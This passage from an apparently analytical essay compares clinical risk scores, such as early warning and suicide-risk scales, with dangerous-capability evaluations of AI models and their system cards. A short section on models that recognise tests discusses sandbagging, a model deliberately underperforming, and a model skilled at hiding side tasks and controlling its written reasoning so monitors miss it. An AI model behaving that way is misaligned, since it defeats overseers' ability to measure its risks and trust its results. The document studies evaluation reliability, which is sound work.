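Hilton returned to the Ontario board with Simpson and Ham in *The increasing influence of risk assessment on forensic patient review board decisions* (2016), which covered hearings held between 2009 and 2012 for 63 maximum-security patients. The psychiatrist's testimony still had the strongest association with the outcome, but this time the patients whom the board transferred had lower VRAG scores than those it detained. The clinicians' opinions also tracked the scores significantly more closely than in earlier research.

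The simplest explanation is that clinicians had started to use the score and the board was following the clinicians, as it always had. *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (Hilton, Harris and colleagues, 2005) reported that forensic decision-makers still did not routinely use actuarial information, so practice would have had a few years to change. The VRAG could then have influenced the board's decisions through the clinicians, even if no board member looked at the score.

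Clinicians might instead have absorbed the research on risk factors. A psychiatrist who has learned that a long criminal record matters more than a shocking offense will agree with the VRAG more often, even without consulting it. The patients may also have differed. In a sample of only 63, a few clearly high-risk or low-risk patients would strengthen the association. Selective citation seems unlikely to explain it, because the researchers found no sign that people cited risk assessments only for higher-risk patients or only when the score agreed with the decision. To tell whether psychiatrists were using the score or had absorbed the research, researchers would need hearings at which the psychiatrist had not seen the score.

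The finding is compatible with the 17% figure, which came from earlier hearings at all levels of security. It suggests that a score is more likely to influence a decision when it reaches the person whose opinion counts. A 2017 presentation from The Royal, an Ottawa hospital, describes an arrangement like this for smaller decisions, such as leave to walk in the grounds. The treatment team sends a risk score with each request, and administrators review the score alongside recent incidents. They can ask for a plan to reduce the risk before they approve the request.

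### Early warning scores

An early warning score is meant to leave less to clinicians' discretion. Nurses measure breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and add up points for abnormal values. A protocol then sets out what to do at each total. The NHS requires acute hospitals in England to use a version called NEWS-2, and guidelines call for an urgent medical review at a score of 5 or more.

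*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) compared scores with what staff did for respiratory patients in Nottingham in late 2019. It covered evenings, nights and weekends, when a team of experienced nurses watches the scores and decides which patients the on-call doctors should see. Of 8,971 sets of observations that scored 5 or more, 586 (6.5%) led to an urgent review.

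That figure does not mean that staff neglected the other 93.5%. A patient who scores 6 all night is counted again each time a nurse takes the readings, even if a doctor has already visited and left a plan. Some people with chronic lung disease have high scores even at their healthiest, and other patients are already getting all the treatment that could help them. The hospital also allowed nurses to filter the alerts. Elsewhere, NEWS-2 has generated more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days, too many for doctors to attend to and still do much else.

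The scores still had some influence. Gonem and colleagues' counts for individual scores allow a rough test of whether care changed sharply at the cut-off.

| NEWS-2 score | Sets of observations | Led to urgent review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,354 | 35 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5,560 | 52 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3,065 | 102 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 2,358 | 117 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 1,639 | 141 | 8.6% |
| 8 | 924 | 91 | 9.8% |

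The chance of a review rises with every point, as it would if nurses were judging by eye. But it increases about 3.5-fold between 4 and 5, where the official threshold lies, and never more than doubles at any other step in the table. Patients who score 5 are somewhat sicker than those who score 4, which may explain some of the increase. Still, nothing about a patient's body changes that abruptly at 5, so the threshold is the most likely reason for the jump.

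Overall, 58% of these reviews led to a change in treatment. At a score of exactly 5, only 38% did, a lower share than at scores on either side. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses may have called the doctor at 5 because of the protocol, and below 5 because something about the patient worried them. If so, the reviews prompted by the score were the least likely to change treatment.

Nurses also used information that the score leaves out. NEWS-2 gives two points to anyone on extra oxygen, however much they need, but among patients on the same amount, those whose requirement had just gone up were 1.8 to 3.4 times as likely to get a review. Of 687 reviews, 101 were for patients who scored below 5. *Early warning scores*, a study of six hospitals, similarly found that 42 of the 160 patients admitted to critical care after a review had scored below the referral threshold of 7. The concern was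 that ward staff who followed the protocol strictly might wait for such patients to get worse.

It is harder to tell whether the Nottingham nurses' judgment was good enough. Of the patients who had at least one urgent review, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the others, and the difference remained after adjustment for average score. The nurses evidently picked out patients who were in more danger than their scores implied. But about 32 of the 437 admissions without an urgent review also ended in death. A review probably could not have helped some of these patients, but it might have helped others.

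Compliance looks worse in studies that start from serious adverse events. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes one hospital's analysis of 144 such events, in which staff had followed the escalation protocol completely in only 12 cases (8%) and had taken observations late in 81%. Because the analysis covered only patients for whom things went wrong, it is weak evidence about compliance in general. A fair test would also audit patients who recovered. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* notes that there is little evidence on how early warning scores affect mortality, and that staff may lose trust in the scores because their accuracy is uneven.

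### Scores that follow the decision

Clinicians often calculate a score after they have judged that a patient is unwell, but a researcher working from records usually has to assume that the score came first. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, describes nurses who saw that something was wrong with a patient and only then calculated an early warning score to convey how serious it was. The score would appear in the chart just before the call to the doctor, as though it had prompted the call.

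The total may also be wrong. In one study in that review, staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of patients, and the response was inadequate in 25.9% of cases. In a simulation, only 11% of nurses trained in a similar score calculated it correctly. But the trained nurses measured the patient's breathing rate about twice as often as untrained colleagues (53% against 25%), and that closer attention may help even when the total is wrong.

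Mistakes like these are presumably honest, but computerized decision support can tempt doctors to enter misleading answers on purpose. Suppose the ordering system requires the findings for a lung-clot score before it accepts a request for a scan. A doctor who has already decided on the scan can pick the answers that get it through. This is easy with the Wells score, because one item records the doctor's own impression, which nobody can disprove. The hospital's records would then show excellent adherence to the rule, even though the score had no effect on the decision to scan.

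An auditor can catch some adjusted scores by comparing what doctors entered with an independent source. If a doctor entered an abnormal blood test result but the laboratory reported a normal one, the entry was false, although not necessarily deliberate. No such check exists for a doctor's impressions, so the scores that rely most on judgment are the easiest to adjust. They are also the scores on which honest raters disagree most. The motive can also be non-clinical. In the Australian GRACE trial, staff filled in some forms late to meet a research quota.

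### Suicide-risk scales

Even if every clinician filled them in promptly and accurately, scales that sort people by suicide risk would have an arithmetic problem, because suicide is rare even among people who have recently harmed themselves. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 patients will die by suicide within the follow-up period. A scale with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 80% of those who will die and clear 80% of those who won't.

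| | Dies by suicide | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale flags as high risk | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Scale does not flag | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,060 people the scale flags, 80 (about 4%) die, and the rest are false alarms. If the group's death rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, about 2% of those flagged would die. At the 1% rate and with the same sensitivity, the scale would need a specificity of about 99.2% for half the people it flags to be true positives.

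Real scales fall well short of the 80% in this example. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) report that a 2017 meta-analysis of 50 years of research found prediction to be only marginally better than chance, with no improvement over that time. They add that unaided judgment has problems too, citing a recent study in which clinicians gave widely different estimates of risk for the same written cases.

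A score can be useful even if only 4% of the patients it flags die. The flagged patients in the table are four times as likely to die as the average patient, and about 15 times as likely as those the scale doesn't flag. How useful that is depends on what the clinician would do about it, as in the treatment-threshold model. Locking up 2,060 people to protect 80 would do enormous harm. A follow-up telephone call does so little harm that a clinic could reasonably offer it to everyone without using the scale. The scale would matter only for care that is too expensive or intrusive to give to everyone but worth giving at a risk of 4%.

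Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the NHS, rejected that use as well. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm, like its 2011 one, told clinicians not to use scales to predict suicide or to decide who should get treatment or go home. One reason appears in the table, where 20 of the 100 deaths are among people the scale did not flag, who would have been the first to lose care. NICE also objected to labels such as "low risk" because they give a false sense of certainty. NHS England has since advised against predictive tools in all mental health settings.

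The best argument for using even a weak score is that assessments are scarce. In a British study that Ouaret Sorr and Ryland cite, up to 30% of patients who came to hospital after self-harm got no psychosocial assessment. Someone was already deciding who would go without, using a method that nobody had written down or tested. A weak score might do better, but it might also make the shortage seem scientifically justified. No trial in these sources has compared such a score with the existing way of deciding.

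Evidence on whether clinicians still use scored tools is mixed. A survey of all 85 NHS mental health organizations, published in 2020, found that risk tools were widespread and that 94% of the tools produced scores meant to inform care. Scored tools had therefore remained common despite the advice in NICE's earlier guideline, published nine years before the survey. Between January 2025 and February 2026, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed 15 NHS doctors and nurses who assessed suicide risk daily, and none routinely used a tool that produced a score.

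Practice may have changed between the two studies, or what organizations had, which the survey covered, could have differed all along from what people did, which the interviews covered. An organization can keep a scored form in its records system while its psychiatrists make decisions without using it. That would be an example of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, but 15 interviewees, most of them senior and eight of them in Oxford, are too few to establish it for the NHS.

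### A new tool meets old habits

The 2026 interviews used OxSATS, a tool built from the records of 53,172 Swedish patients who had harmed themselves. It combines 11 facts, such as psychiatric history and the method of self-harm, into a percentage risk of suicide within six months and within twelve months, but doesn't label the risk as high or low. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, who work at the university where OxSATS was developed, asked the clinicians to apply it to two written cases.

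Most of the 15 clinicians liked the tool. Eleven preferred a percentage to a category, and ten praised its ease of use. The clinicians rated its agreement with their own judgment at about 3.8 out of 5. All of them insisted that clinical judgment must stay central, and nine complained that the tool leaves out factors such as social support, life events and suicidal thoughts.

Clinicians said that when they disagreed with the tool, they followed their own judgment, but would take a second look if its percentage was higher than they expected. Over half thought the tool's figure for the more dangerous case was too low. If they behaved this way in practice, the score could make them more worried but rarely less. Doctors in the Dutch chest-pain trial showed the same asymmetry when they kept patients in hospital despite low scores. The main argument for such a tool is that it frees resources for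 the patients who need them most, and a tool that can only add caution will not do that.

Clinicians' approval of a tool in an interview is also weak evidence that they would use it. These clinicians were judging hypothetical patients, with no other patients waiting and no consequences, and were speaking to a researcher who had come to ask about the tool. Six said, without being asked, that they would try it after further validation.

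### The reasons clinicians give

Waern, Kaiser and Salander Renberg (2016), in *Psychiatrists' experiences of suicide assessment*, asked 15 Swedish psychiatrists to describe recent consultations with suicidal patients. Most spoke of a gut feeling based on eye contact, tone of voice and whether the patient's emotion matched the words. They found patients with blunted emotions especially hard to assess. The great majority were negative about rating scales when asked directly. One thought that going through question after question could make it harder to get a truthful answer. Another warned that scales could create a false sense of security.

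Several doctors admitted that they did not follow the guidelines that called for structured assessment. Some were uneasy about this, because they had learned in medical school to add up risk factors and were now relying on something they couldn't explain. Some said they still ran through the risk factors in their heads while they talked to the patient. In a chart audit, these doctors would count as not having used a scale, although the items on it may have shaped their decisions. They may also overestimate how thoroughly they go through the list, since nobody can check.

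Surgeons gave some different reasons. In *Emergency Laparotomy Risk Assessment*, Hewitt, Milton and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Australian surgeons and junior doctors about tools that estimate the risk of dying after a laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen. Professional bodies recommend such an estimate before every emergency laparotomy. A national audit found an estimate for 52% of patients, and an earlier South Australian study by the same group found one documented for only 10%.

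Many of the surgeons blamed lack of time. A registrar who has just seen one patient may have several more waiting. But one consultant said a score had taken two minutes, and another pointed out that no patient reaches the operating theater without blood tests, so surgeons do make time for results they need. When they blame lack of time, they may be politely saying that the score isn't worth two minutes. Lack of time is a better explanation for the Swedish psychiatrists, for whom a structured assessment took up a good part of a short consultation.

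Some surgeons said they used the scores in name only, because the audits recommended them. Others calculated a score only after deciding against an operation, when they wanted "ammunition" for the conversation with the family. One consultant said the argument was to advise against operating and then add, "by the way, the NELA score is really bad" (NELA is the British audit that produced the score).

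If surgeons mostly calculate scores for patients they don't intend to operate on, the records will repeatedly show high scores followed by no operation. Anyone studying those records would be badly misled, because the scores would seem to have determined the decisions, and the evidence to the contrary would be in the 90% of patients who were never scored. Hewitt and colleagues' interviews can't show how common this habit is, partly because the study sought out people with strong opinions and the interviewer was a surgical registrar who worked with some of them. The interviews do show why researchers need to know which patients were never scored.

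Confirmation also has legitimate uses. The 20 American outpatient physicians interviewed for *From Calculation to Communication* (2024) used risk calculators to improve or check their judgment and to motivate patients. A doctor who already believes that a patient needs to lower their cholesterol may find that a percentage persuades the patient when advice has not. The score then changes the patient's decision but not the doctor's, so a study that recorded only what doctors prescribed would miss part of its effect.

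Surgeons also used scores to persuade colleagues. One consultant cited them to convince intensive care to take a patient, or an anesthetist to start an operation sooner. Several said a high estimate helped them decide whether to operate themselves or leave the case to a trainee, which affects care but is not the decision most people would think the score was for. Surgeons in small hospitals also valued the estimate when deciding whether to transfer someone before operating. The NHS clinicians likewise hoped OxSATS would give different services a shared language.

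Junior doctors have more to gain from a score than senior doctors, and less freedom to ignore it. Among the American physicians, residents used more calculators than senior doctors did, and used them more often. A list of risk factors can teach doctors who haven't yet developed a gut feeling. Senior NHS clinicians worried that juniors might trust the number too much. In the Australian hospitals, whether juniors calculated a score often depended on the preferences of the surgeon on call, while the consultants blamed missing scores on the constant turnover of juniors. Some juniors couldn't fill in the form properly because it asked them to predict blood loss or contamination inside the abdomen, which required the judgment the tool was supposed to supply.

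Fear of blame is the hardest motive to establish. Waern and colleagues note that reviews after a suicide often criticize the risk assessment, which gives a doctor good reason to have one on file. Yet when the psychiatrists talked about responsibility, they mostly meant responsibility for what they did to patients. Some had detained patients because they felt too uncertain to release them, knowing that those patients might never trust a psychiatrist again. A completed scale evidently did not relieve that fear. A score had a more concrete legal value for surgeons. Patients are entitled to hear about a serious risk of death before they consent, and some surgeons wrote the estimate on the consent form as proof that they had discussed it.

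The same fear can also lead clinicians not to score. If a psychiatrist records a high score, sends the patient home on good clinical grounds and the patient dies, a lawyer will read the score first. A note that describes the conversation and explains the decision is easier to defend than a score that seems to contradict the decision.

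## How reliable dangerous-capability scores are

Clinicians sometimes had good reason to distrust a score, because raters disagreed about it or it predicted outcomes poorly. People who decide whether to release an AI model may distrust a dangerous-capability score for similar reasons. A model's score also depends heavily on the tools and instructions that testers give it, and the catastrophe it is meant to help prevent has almost no precedent. Both of these problems are milder in medicine.

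### From a threat to a number

A company that fears its next model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and what now stops them. The experts who write it may misjudge the obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from working in a laboratory, is a weak defense, though many people take comfort from it. They reason that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a company that tests whether its model can teach advanced technique is measuring an obstacle that some attackers would never face.

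The company then picks 40 tasks to represent the help an attacker would need. The tasks may leave out something important, or suit the model unusually well or badly. Testers then use prompting, tools and training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. If they do this poorly, the model looks weaker than it is. A person or a program grades each answer, and may fail a sound one or pass one that would not work. The score is the share of tasks passed, and it also varies by chance from one run to the next.

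Finally, the company compares the score with its capability threshold. If the threshold is written in words, someone has to translate it into a number. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.80 cut-off does not follow from the threshold's wording. Amazon researchers chose two of their cut-offs, 10% and 70%, in discussion with experts, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

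Even if every earlier step went well, 40 tasks are too few to judge a model that scores near the threshold. Suppose the company's threshold is 50% and the model passes 18 tasks, or 45%. If the tasks are a random sample of those the company could have set, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 0.079. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 30% to 60%, so the company can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. A rule-out, meaning a finding that a model is below a threshold, should require the whole interval to lie below 50%, so the model could pass at most about 13 tasks. The company would need about 380 tasks to distinguish 45% from 50%.

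Hospitals have the same trouble when a patient's Glasgow score is close to the cut-off for calling the trauma team.

### Running the same test again

Many tests now use agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 programming tasks, with two sets of tools and two settings for how much chance enters the model's choice of words. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The scores of the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the chance setting was zero.

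An overall score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), another test of programming agents, five runs of one setup gave nearly the same overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 0–100 scale. But of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The Chinese nurses' Glasgow scores likewise looked more consistent overall than they were for individual patients.

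The instability of single tasks matters most when a threshold requires success on all of them. One Anthropic test measures whether a model can design DNA that evades commercial screening. To reach even the lower level of concern, the model must meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with at least one method. A model with a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks would pass all ten in a single run only 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a company that ran such a test once would probably miss the model's ability.

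Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons with a fixed threshold. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents attempted the same program-optimization tasks three times, and the same agents came first, second and last in every round. But one of the others, GLM-5.2, scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2%, so it would have crossed a 17% threshold in two of the three rounds.

Repeating a test removes only some of the uncertainty in its score. Suppose that in the 40-task example, the model always passes eight tasks, never passes 12, and has an even chance on the other 20. The 30% to 60% interval already includes the random variation from a single run. If the company repeated the test until that variation averaged out, the interval would still be about 34% to 56%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

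*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability with the intraclass correlation that clinical researchers use. The researchers gave agents four scientific tasks, each in 432 setups, and ran every setup five times. In 42% of the setups, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. A single run had a reliability of 0.39, or 0.46 counting only runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt. By comparison, reliability was 0.56 for the day-hospital staff who rated patients' functioning in Norway and 0.92 for the clinicians who scored the Static-99.

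Averaging several runs makes a score more reliable. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average of k runs is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.46, the average of five runs has a reliability of 2.30 / 2.84, or 0.81. Wiedmann and colleagues also concluded that comparing setups takes about five runs. An AI developer can usually run an automated test five times, whereas it would be expensive for a hospital to have five nurses score every patient.

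### What the testers give the model

Elicitation can change a score much more than chance does. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the programming tasks with a minimal set of tools and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. Another model's score rose from 20.4% to 31.4% when the researchers allowed more randomness in its choice of words.

Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much information they gave the agent about the task, how it reasoned, whether the prompt included an instruction to check its work, how much time it had, and the size of the model. In the main experiments, information about the task had the largest effect on scores, larger than model size. Extra time raised the large model's scores but lowered those of the smaller ones. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 instead, time had the largest effect. A setup that gets the highest score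 from one model may therefore lower another model's score.

Adding tools can even make a capable model look weak. On a set of astronomy questions, a model answered 97% correctly by itself. Agents built on it also had access to a less accurate specialist astronomy model. They used it in almost every run and averaged 69%, so their results alone would have understated the underlying model's accuracy by 28 percentage points.

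But more resources do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) estimates how one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would grow with the amount of text it could process. A much larger allowance brought almost no improvement. Some low scores do reflect a lack of ability, although testers can't rule out that a setup they never tried would have worked.

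The right score also depends on the threat. One of the models in the 60,000 attempts solved 34% of tasks on the first try, 53% at least once in five tries, and 16% in all five. If an attacker can check each result and try again, a developer should give more weight to the 53% than to the 34%.

Safeguards can lower a model's score, much as a sedative lowers a patient's Glasgow score. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biological tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

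Outside evaluators usually find elicitation harder than developers do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who can often only send the model questions and read its answers, with little information about how the company built it. The research group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who have to wait for a model's public release also face its safeguards, and usage limits may keep them from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. Poor access mostly leads evaluators to miss capabilities, but they can also overstate a risk because they can't rerun a test that gave a surprising result or see the result's context.

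A developer's own testers and outside testers sometimes agree. Anthropic reports that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, supported its view that Mythos 5.1 remains well below the company's human researchers in automating AI research. When the two disagree, a reader deciding whom to believe needs to know whether both tested the same version of the model with the same tools.

### Who grades the answers

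Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the format itself may mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice questions about weapons knowledge will misstate the real risk, based on results from other kinds of safety tests. Open-ended answers are closer to what an attacker would need, but someone has to judge them.

Automatic grading can be wrong in both directions. Anthropic warns that the grading program for its DNA-screening test may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of the ten pathogens. Anthropic is not confident that score differences on this test correspond to differences in real-world success, and it plans to stop using the test.

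AI models also serve as graders, and their scores can vary when they grade the same work twice. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi et al. (2026) had AI judges rate the records of research agents on ten dimensions. When a judge rated the same record twice, the two scores differed by an average of 0.00 to 0.16, depending on the dimension. On eight of the ten dimensions, this difference was smaller than the difference between two separate runs of the same agent, so grading added less noise than the agent's own inconsistency. Repeatable grading may still be wrong, as with coma scores. To check, developers have to compare AI judges' scores with human experts' scores on the same answers.

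Experts also sometimes disagree. Three chemistry experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, so an average would not reflect any one expert's experience. Each worked on their own scenario, so the gap may reflect how they used the model as well as how strictly they rated it.

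Amazon's procedure was more careful. Gupta and colleagues had two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rate each attack plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Another expert joined when two ratings differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or when two likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Few hospital scores get that much scrutiny. The experts could still only predict whether the plans would succeed, because nobody could ethically carry them out.

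### Whether a high score means real help

Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This score doesn't show that a novice could use o3 to do virology. Researchers test that with human uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, including o3, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

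This result does not rule out a dangerous amount of help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To rule out uplift, a developer needs to set a margin in advance, like the one in the Australian non-inferiority trial of fall-risk scoring, and run a trial large enough to test against it.

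The partial results suggest some benefit. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the people with AI than of those without it reached the step. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

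In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that much of the failure at one laboratory task was in a step that people do on a computer, where the models had often given bad advice. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong fragments and later used the wrong ones. By checking laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and a workable method, so the success rate at the manual step was as high as 12 in 29 (41%), not 12 in 56 (21%). This weakens the explanation that an AI can't teach novices manual skills. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several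 of the earlier models' mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

Trials done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison.

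The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so a benchmark that tests the model by itself can overstate what a novice gets from it. Similarly, accurate survival forecasts in the SUPPORT trial did not change what physicians did. But attackers need not be novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

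The Amazon study shows how an impressive model can fail to help. In it, 527 participants with limited scientific training wrote attack plans, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans met Amazon's standard for material uplift. That standard required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Requiring both makes false alarms less likely but increases the chance of missing a real effect. Emergency doctors generally make the opposite trade-off, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

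Small trials offer even less support for ruling out a dangerous capability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam, then awaiting release, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and the developer used it as one input to its risk assessment. The researchers excluded a participant who didn't finish. Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures, which is more cautious because people may quit when a model isn't helping them.

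### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous capability. To rule out a capability, a developer needs a test that a dangerous model would pass and its own model fails. Once every new model passes, the test can't rule out the capability in any of them. But passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the test may be easier than a real attack.

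This can happen long before scores approach 100%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that includes images, human experts average 0.221, and Anthropic treats any model that matches them as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Two earlier models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the same version of the test, but 0.59 and 0.56 on the previous version, so a technical update reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable when all the models are so far above the experts. But a shift of that size could change whether a model near the expert average counts as notable.

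Two of the criteria in Amazon's test have a similar weakness. All four types of weapon exceeded both the 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction and the 70% cut-off for technical instructions. Only the criteria based on estimates of uplift or the chance of a successful attack distinguished between the weapon types.

The meaning of a high score on a saturated test is also open to dispute. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but if a developer accepts low scores as reassuring and sets high ones aside as inconclusive, the test can only count in favor of release.

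Developers can respond by building harder tests, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, or by relying more on judgment, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6. They can also drop the score and take precautions for everyone at risk, as recent guidelines on hospital falls advise. Anthropic does something similar when it applies its safeguards to models that may have crossed the first chemical and biological threshold, without waiting for proof.

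### Models that recognize a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may also do worse on a dangerous task than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Psychiatric assessments have a similar problem, since a patient who wants to leave hospital knows what the assessment is for and can adjust their answers.

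Unlike variation between runs, this kind of underperformance may lower every score. If a model underperforms each time, five runs will produce similar scores that are all too low. Better prompts may not help either.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The second finding makes the first less reassuring, because a monitor is more likely to miss sandbagging when the model is good at concealing it.

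### Forecasting something that has not happened

Medical researchers can check a score's predictions against what later happens to patients, and they sometimes have records of tens of thousands of patients, as they did for OxSATS. No comparable record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI. If a developer released 12 models that had passed its tests and no catastrophe followed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of catastrophe would still be about 22% per model, assuming the risk was equal and independent for each.

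Gupta and colleagues partly worked around this by basing some of their cut-offs on how often past attempts to use such weapons succeeded. This loosely ties the cut-offs to real events, but not to attacks in which the attacker had a capable AI model.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results of a completed trial and each other's forecasts. Agreement among forecasters is a form of reliability, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks in that trial, but 5.2% did.

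## What model cards report and what safety frameworks say a score triggers

Outsiders cannot watch an AI company decide whether to release a model, so they rely on its model cards and safety framework. Researchers have studied the cards for years, mostly to see what companies disclose. The frameworks have changed a lot since the first ones appeared in 2023.

### From two pages to hundreds

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their cards were a page or two long and showed how well a model worked for different groups of people. For example, someone considering a smile detector could check whether it made more mistakes with older faces. The cards were for people choosing among models that developers had already decided to release.

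Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, later made the card a standard file. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues checked which sections of the template developers had filled in on about 32,000 of these cards. Developers most often completed the section on training, and least often those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. In *EvalCards* (2025), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and noted that the original template had no separate section for safety tests.

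The companies with the most capable models now write system cards, some of which run to hundreds of pages. A disclosure table that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compiled in late 2025 shows how much their coverage varies in length. Anthropic devoted 12 pages of its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tests of whether the model could automate AI research. xAI covered biology, chemistry and hacking in two pages of its card for Grok-4.

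### What researchers have looked for

To tell how a test affected a release decision, a reader would need to know the score, what the developer concluded from it, whether that conclusion put the model over a threshold, and what the developer then did. Of these, researchers have mostly checked whether developers report the score.

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed the major developers' reports to see whether each had tested its models without safeguards, with them, or both. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for its o1 model. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version refused. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a meaningful uplift. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no detailed results of either kind.

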